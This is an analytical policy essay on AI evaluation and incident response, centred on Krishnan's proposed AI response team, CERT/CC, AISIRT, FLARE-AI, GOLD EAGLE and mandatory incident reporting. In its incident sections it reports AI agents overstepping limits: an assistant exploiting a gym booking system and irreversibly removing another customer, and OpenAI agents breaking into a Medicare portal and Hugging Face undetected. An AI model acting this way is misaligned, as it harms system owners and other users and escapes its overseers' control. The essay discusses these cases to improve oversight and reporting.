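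They also concede that if benchmark results do not reliably predict how an agent behaves in use, the evidence for certifying it remains weak. This affects Krishnan's 2023 proposals, because a validation report based mainly on benchmarks would then give a buyer false confidence. The motto is too strong, though, because a government can ban a use, or make a company pay for the harm it causes, without first measuring the system's general reliability.

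AIMSEC and Microsoft Research planned a larger workshop for 22 and 23 October 2026, inviting 120 people from universities, companies, government and civil society to define shared standards for evaluating agents. In early December AIMSEC's website listed no findings from it, but the summary of the 2025 meeting had taken six months to appear.

One of the center's published results is more about improving models than measuring them. In August 2026 the center announced that a method by Krishnan and Padman helps smaller, cheaper models reach up to 86 percent of a large model's performance on clinical tasks. This could help rural hospitals, but the figure is relative and describes the best case. If the large model got 80 percent of cases right, the smaller one would get at most about 69 percent. A hospital would need to know the smaller model's absolute error rates, with margins of error, before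 buying it.

### What deploying organisations must do

Krishnan's testimony put few duties on the organisations that use AI, but he has paid more attention to them since. WITS lists his keynote "From Policy to Practice" under both its 2024 and 2025 conferences. The program gives only the title, which mentions research directions for "Responsible AI By Design". AIMSEC lists a November 2025 talk, "Two Heads Are Better Than One", on how to put AI to work "with People, Processes, and Trust". His October lecture to INFORMS had nearly the same main title, and the INFORMS report on it gives a fuller account of his thinking.

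In that lecture he invoked the "70-20-10 principle", a business rule of thumb that usually puts 70 percent of the effort into people and processes, 20 percent into technology and data, and 10 percent into algorithms. The split is not a scientific finding, but his use of it suggests he thinks organisations go wrong when they buy an accurate model and change nothing else.

His example was software that listens to a medical consultation and writes a summary for the patient's record. It can save the doctor time, but the clinic must decide how to govern the records and what happens to the people who used to transcribe them. Krishnan cited a 2024 estimate that AI can do at least half the tasks in about 18 percent of occupations. He also said that 45 percent of people who are strong candidates for other roles do not know it, and proposed using AI to match workers' skills to new jobs. Such a tool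 would need testing, since someone could lose a career over a bad match.

Krishnan treats measurement as part of adopting AI. The ResWORK Institute's *ResWORK Seminar by Prof. Ramayya Krishnan* (2025) describes his interest in the evaluation and deployment gaps that make AI hard to adopt, and in field tests and worker mobility inside large organisations. Lorong AI's *The One About Evals & Paradigms* says he planned to discuss "evaluation cards" in Singapore, along with documents describing data, models and whole systems, in both static and dynamic versions. A card that changes with the system would be more useful to a buyer than the general model cards he criticised in 2023.

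Tabassi and colleagues likewise call for research on whether an organisation is ready for agents, including the cost of redesigning jobs and the effects on staff. This is sensible, but it favours large employers. A small clinic can rarely spare people to run a pilot, so it would have to rely on results from clinics that may differ from it.

### Access and independence

Leading AI companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results useful. Access alone is not enough, as the title suggests. An evaluator could spend a month inside a company and run thousands of tests without learning how the product treats rural customers, if none of the tests included any. Evidence also requires a precise question, enough suitable cases, and freedom to publish an unwelcome answer. AIMSEC's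 methods can help with all of these except the freedom to publish, which depends on contracts or law.

Yet Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that evaluators often get limited use of the model, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The cities with the road-repair tool had a similar problem because the developers did not share their code, and better statistics would not have persuaded them to.

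AIMSEC's own independence is open to question too. In September 2023, Krishnan urged Congress to give NIST a larger role, and a year later NIST funded the center, with him in charge of its research. He took this position before the award, so the money does not explain it, but his university was already working with NIST by then. He therefore supports NIST as a partner, and Congress should also hear from people with no stake in NIST's budget.

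The funding could matter more for the choice of subjects than for the quality of any single method, because other researchers can check a published paper or rerun open-source code. The grant program supports research that fits NIST's objectives, which in 2024 included fairness. If NIST lost interest in comparing error rates between groups after the White House's 2025 instructions on diversity, equity and inclusion, AIMSEC might do less of that work, and outsiders would find it hard to notice that studies were missing.

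Industry money would also bring conflicts of interest. Microsoft sells AI agents, and its research arm co-hosted the October workshop. AIMSEC's website lists Zico Kolter, one of the center's faculty members, as a member of OpenAI's board. Tabassi and colleagues doubt that grants alone can sustain independent evaluators, and call for experiments with other ways to pay them. For example, developers could pay into a common fund that a separate body uses to hire evaluators, so that no company chooses who tests its product.

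## The proposed AI incident response team and what followed

Tests before release miss some failures, and people find new ways to attack systems already in use. Krishnan told the Senate Commerce Committee in 2023 that somebody would still have to respond quickly to such problems even if Congress adopted all his transparency measures. A bank can't learn from an accurate label on a model's training data that a hacker found a way last night to make its chatbot reveal account details. Krishnan proposed a "trust infrastructure" for this, which he called the AI lead response team (ALRT), or "AI CERT".

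Some pieces of it already existed. The AI Incident Database collected reports of harm, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the government, catalogued ways of attacking AI systems. Krishnan praised both but said the problem needed "an institutional solution". The people who run a database can record the bank's leak, but they aren't responsible for finding other banks that use the same model and helping them protect themselves.

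### The CERT precedent

Krishnan modeled the proposed team on the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer through flaws in common software. It disabled thousands of machines, by one rough estimate a tenth of the internet. Programmers at several universities soon worked out how to stop it, but they struggled to tell everyone else, partly because many sites had disconnected for safety. The Defense Department's research agency then paid Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) to set up CERT as a team that people could contact in an emergency.

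The team's coordination center, CERT/CC, still helps people deal with software flaws. A researcher might find a flaw in a program that 40 companies build into their products, but know only one of those companies. CERT/CC can alert the others privately, give them time to prepare a fix, and then publish a warning. It did this by email for decades. In 2020 it moved the work to VINCE, a web platform where the finder, the vendors and the coordinators can discuss a case together, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates.

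CERT/CC cannot order a vendor to fix a flaw. Its main leverage is that it normally publishes the flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a fix is ready, so a vendor that ignores CERT/CC's first message knows roughly when customers and attackers will learn of it.

### The team Krishnan wanted

ALRT would connect AI vendors with the organisations and people that use their products. Krishnan listed five capabilities it would need. Its staff would catalogue incidents and vulnerabilities and recommend solutions. They would coordinate open, restricted and classified work, so that they could respond to both commercial threats and national security threats, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. They would need deep technical knowledge of AI, and also knowledge of the fields in which people use it. For example, an AI specialist can see that a model sometimes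 misplaces a decimal point in a drug dose, but a pharmacist knows for which drugs that would be fatal. Finally, they would have to bring companies, officials and academics together.

In a written answer to the Senate Commerce Committee, Krishnan added forensic analysis to the team's proposed duties. The team would investigate failures and pass its findings to the developers, who would update their models. Such investigations usually require records of what the system did, and often access to the model itself, but his proposal gave the team no power to demand either.

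Krishnan wanted Congress to set ALRT up quickly through existing federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), with help from NIST. FFRDCs are private or university bodies that work for the government on long contracts. He named the SEI and MITRE in his opening statement. Using them would save years of hiring. He also wanted ALRT to test and verify models, which could conflict with its other work. Because ALRT would rely on vendors to report their failures voluntarily, it would have a reason to be lenient when publishing their test results.

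A month later, the national advisory committee (NAIAC), of which Krishnan was a member, recommended much the same body. Its *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) proposed an "AI Lead Rapid Response Team" sponsored by several agencies. The committee suggested using cybersecurity's response system as a benchmark but warned against duplicating it.

### How AI failures differ from software flaws

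The comparison with CERT works best when an analyst can reproduce a failure. Many software flaws appear every time someone enters the same input, but language models usually generate text partly at random, so a failure may appear only occasionally. If a chatbot leaks account details in 2 percent of attempts, an analyst who tries 50 times has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of seeing a leak and would need 149 attempts to reach 95 percent. To be 95 percent confident that a fix has reduced leaks to less than one in 1,000 attempts, the analyst would need about 3,000 attempts without a leak. The developer would also have to keep the old version of the model, since otherwise the analyst might be testing a different one.

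Agents are harder to investigate because they act in a changing environment. An expert quoted by Scimex, an Australian science news service, said that an agent may behave very differently if its tools, access, time or safeguards change. An analyst might therefore have to rebuild the whole setting in which the agent failed.

Fixing the failure can also be difficult. A programmer can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, but no single line in a model makes it leak account details. The developer can train the model further, filter its answers or restrict what it can access. An attacker may get around the training and the filter by rewording the request, and all three measures can make the product less useful.

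If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can at least update every customer's version at once, which is faster than waiting for millions of people to install a patch. But the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model may exist in dozens of products built on the same technology.

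Sometimes it is unclear what needs fixing. ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, discussed a report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The gym can close the gap in its booking system, as it would with any software flaw. But the assistant would still tend to use such gaps, and it might do the same thing with another booking system, such as a dentist's.

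### AISIRT and FLARE-AI

Congress did not create ALRT, but Carnegie Mellon built something similar. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that the SEI began work on the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in the summer of 2023. The team was partly operating by August and fully by October. Krishnan testified in September, after this work had begun, so he was probably recommending nationally what his own university had already started.

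AISIRT has a narrower remit than he proposed for ALRT. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* says the team would cover all sorts of AI systems but describes its work mainly in terms of attacks and security weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the team focuses on systems that defence and national security organisations use. It probably would not handle a complaint from someone whose job application was rejected by a biased model.

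After six months, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill of the SEI said the team had found that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, and that existing security processes were a mature base to build on. These findings support Krishnan's choice of CERT as a model, at least for security. But McIlvenny and Touhill also said that the complexity of AI systems made diagnosis harder and that the tools for finding AI vulnerabilities were inadequate. McIlvenny expected at least a fifth of the team's structure to change.

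A simpler problem is that people who find AI flaws often don't know whom to tell. McIlvenny said they usually report a flaw to one vendor and don't check whether other vendors' products have the same weakness. FLARE-AI, an open-source platform launched in July 2026, lets anyone report a flaw, vulnerability or incident by filling in a form. It turns the answers into a standard machine-readable report and sends it to the recipients the user selects, such as the developer, a government agency, an incident database or the SEI.

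Reports sent to the SEI arrive through VINCE. Staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review them and, if they see a need, contact the affected companies. The staff can also give a flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier that security teams use to confirm they are discussing the same flaw. FLARE-AI makes many of the connections that Krishnan wanted ALRT to make. But nobody has to use it, and a company that receives a report can ignore it.

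### GOLD EAGLE and the October 2026 memo

The White House (2026) announced GOLD EAGLE, a new federal clearinghouse, on 14 July, following an executive order President Trump signed in June. The Treasury leads it, with the Defense Department and CISA, the federal cyber security agency. GOLD EAGLE mostly concerns flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, while ALRT was meant to handle failures of AI itself. These categories overlap because AI products contain ordinary software, but a model that gives bad medical advice would fall outside GOLD EAGLE's purpose.

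AI has made finding flaws much easier than fixing them. *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, notes that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month of one project. GOLD EAGLE is supposed to check vulnerability reports, remove duplicates and decide which flaws to fix first.

Accounts differ on how GOLD EAGLE connects to VINCE. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the White House said VINCE would take in the reports. K&L Gates describes GOLD EAGLE as a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, is closer to K&L Gates's account, citing CISA guidance to keep using VINCE for traditional reports.

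On 7 October 2026 Krishnan and two Carnegie Mellon colleagues, Eric Heim and Vyas Sekar, published a policy memo, *A National Federated Agentic Cyber Range*. A cyber range is an isolated network where people or AI agents can attack software without harming anyone. According to AIMSEC, the memo proposes a national network of accredited testing sites that follow shared rules. The sites would help organisations that cannot afford testing, and would send verified findings to GOLD EAGLE and VINCE.

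ALRT would have responded mainly to problems already found, while the testing sites would look for weaknesses before an attacker found them. A rural hospital, for example, could have a site test its patient records software, and if the site found a flaw, every other hospital with the same software could benefit. The security expert Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could do real good by checking findings before they reached software maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

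However, the network would add findings to a system that already has too many. Moussouris said that CERT/CC lacked the analysts for a program of GOLD EAGLE's size and reports might wait weeks or months. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought AI tools had already become much better at separating real flaws from false ones. If he is right, paying people to write and install fixes would do more good than paying for another set of testers. The testing sites would be most valuable if they also helped the rural hospital install the fix.

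### The Medicare breach and the duty to report

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

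If someone had reported the breach early, an effective ALRT could have compared OpenAI's record of the agent's actions with the portal's access records. It could also have warned other organisations with similar portals about whatever weakness the agent had used, and helped OpenAI find out why the agent had used it. But ALRT could have done none of this without a report, and Krishnan did not propose in his testimony that anyone be required to make one. ALRT would also have been an American body, so it would have needed an arrangement for alerting the Australian government.

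The newer channels have the same weakness. FLARE-AI depends on someone choosing to file a report. GOLD EAGLE is voluntary, and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that companies should report active incidents through other channels.

An incident team should have separate rules for telling victims and telling the public. CERT/CC keeps a software flaw secret for a while so that vendors can fix it before criminals learn about it. That is a good reason not to publicize a portal's weakness, but the portal's owner needs to know about it to secure the system and check what the intruder saw. If the team applied CERT/CC's custom to victims too, a delay in telling them could look reasonable.

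A legal duty to report would help only if the company knew what had happened. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that when another OpenAI agent broke into the technology company Hugging Face, OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained. If the reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, companies that monitor their agents poorly will have fewer incidents to report, so the law would also have to require reasonable monitoring.

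Australia already had a related legal gap. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare payments, noted in its 2022 plans that it could not compel outside organisations to tell it about breaches involving its customers' credentials, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. A federal auditor recommended new powers over organisations that suffer breaches. A law for AI agents would also have to cover the developer of an agent that breaks into someone else's system.

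In November 2023, soon after Krishnan testified, the national advisory committee recommended monitoring emerging AI risks through "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine (NAIAC, 2025). American drug companies must report serious side effects to the regulator, while doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, proposes a similar mix for AI. Companies would have to report certain incidents promptly, and voluntary reports would supplement these mandatory ones.

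Voluntary reporting has advantages. People may be more willing to describe a near miss if they don't expect a penalty, and a small company can report without hiring a lawyer. But companies are often least willing to share the most important facts. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* observes that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release. It compares this to social media, where policymakers knew little about emerging harms until there was a crisis.

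*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions several uses for the information besides preventing a repeat: discovering new risks, judging whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers. An insurer that saw only the incidents companies chose to disclose would probably set its premiums too low.

A mandatory reporting rule could be fairly narrow. If a developer learned that its agent had entered a system without permission, the rule might give it 72 hours to tell the system's owner and a national response body. Reporting near misses could stay voluntary. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", but several of its categories involve death, injury or catastrophic risk. A breach with minor direct effects could easily fall outside those categories, even if it revealed a serious fault in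 the agent.

### The danger of pooling vulnerabilities

A central body that receives reports of unfixed flaws becomes an attractive target. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that hackers could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place" instead of attacking more than a thousand software projects one by one. FDD called for strict access controls and continuous monitoring from the start. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that White House officials said they were creating a system to distribute information about vulnerabilities without leaks.

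The longer flaws take to fix, the more unfixed flaws a thief could find in the database. Under Little's law, a basic result in operations research, the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. If 300 flaws arrive each week and take four weeks to fix, the database will hold about 1,200 unfixed flaws. If a shortage of analysts stretches the wait to 12 weeks, it will hold about 3,600. Hiring more analysts would therefore reduce the number of unfixed flaws exposed to theft.

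Reports about AI can themselves be dangerous. Exploiting a software flaw from its description may take skill, but anyone who can copy a prompt that gets a model to help with a biological weapon can use it. ALRT would have kept such prompts alongside classified material, and would have needed to store them separately from routine reports and let very few people see them.

Companies may also worry about what the government will do with their reports. The executive order has the Treasury consult the director of the National Security Agency, which uses software flaws for espionage and also helps defend against them. The law firm K&L Gates points out that an FFRDC must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, which for the SEI is the Defense Department. The firm also questions whether a report sent through a university's platform would qualify for the legal protections Congress gave companies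 that share information on cyber threats. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September 2026. An official told The Record in July that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

### Carnegie Mellon's interest

Carnegie Mellon benefits from much of what Krishnan has recommended. It operates the SEI, which runs CERT/CC, VINCE and AISIRT and helped build GOLD EAGLE's intake platform. The 2026 memo proposes sending findings to VINCE. In 2023 Krishnan asked Congress to use FFRDCs and named the SEI as a candidate, but did not mention in his opening statement that his university ran it. None of this suggests that he stood to gain personally, and senators could easily have learned who ran the SEI, but he should still have told them.

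The university has a good case on the merits. K&L Gates explains that FFRDCs must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies, so that businesses can trust them with sensitive information. Moussouris, who criticised GOLD EAGLE's design, said that researchers and vendors had come to trust CERT/CC over decades. She was much more doubtful about the Treasury, which had neither that history nor experience coordinating vulnerabilities.

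The FFRDC rules govern how the SEI behaves after it gets the work, but they do not establish that it should get the work, and there are alternatives. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing a great job and that the government should restore CISA's staff instead of creating a new clearinghouse. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and Chainguard have all launched coordination projects, though companies that sell software or security services have interests too.

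Moussouris wanted the government to record a baseline so that people could later judge whether GOLD EAGLE had helped. It would be fair to judge the SEI the same way. If the SEI published how long reports waited for an analyst and how many led to an installed fix, Congress could compare it with the other projects before renewing its funding.
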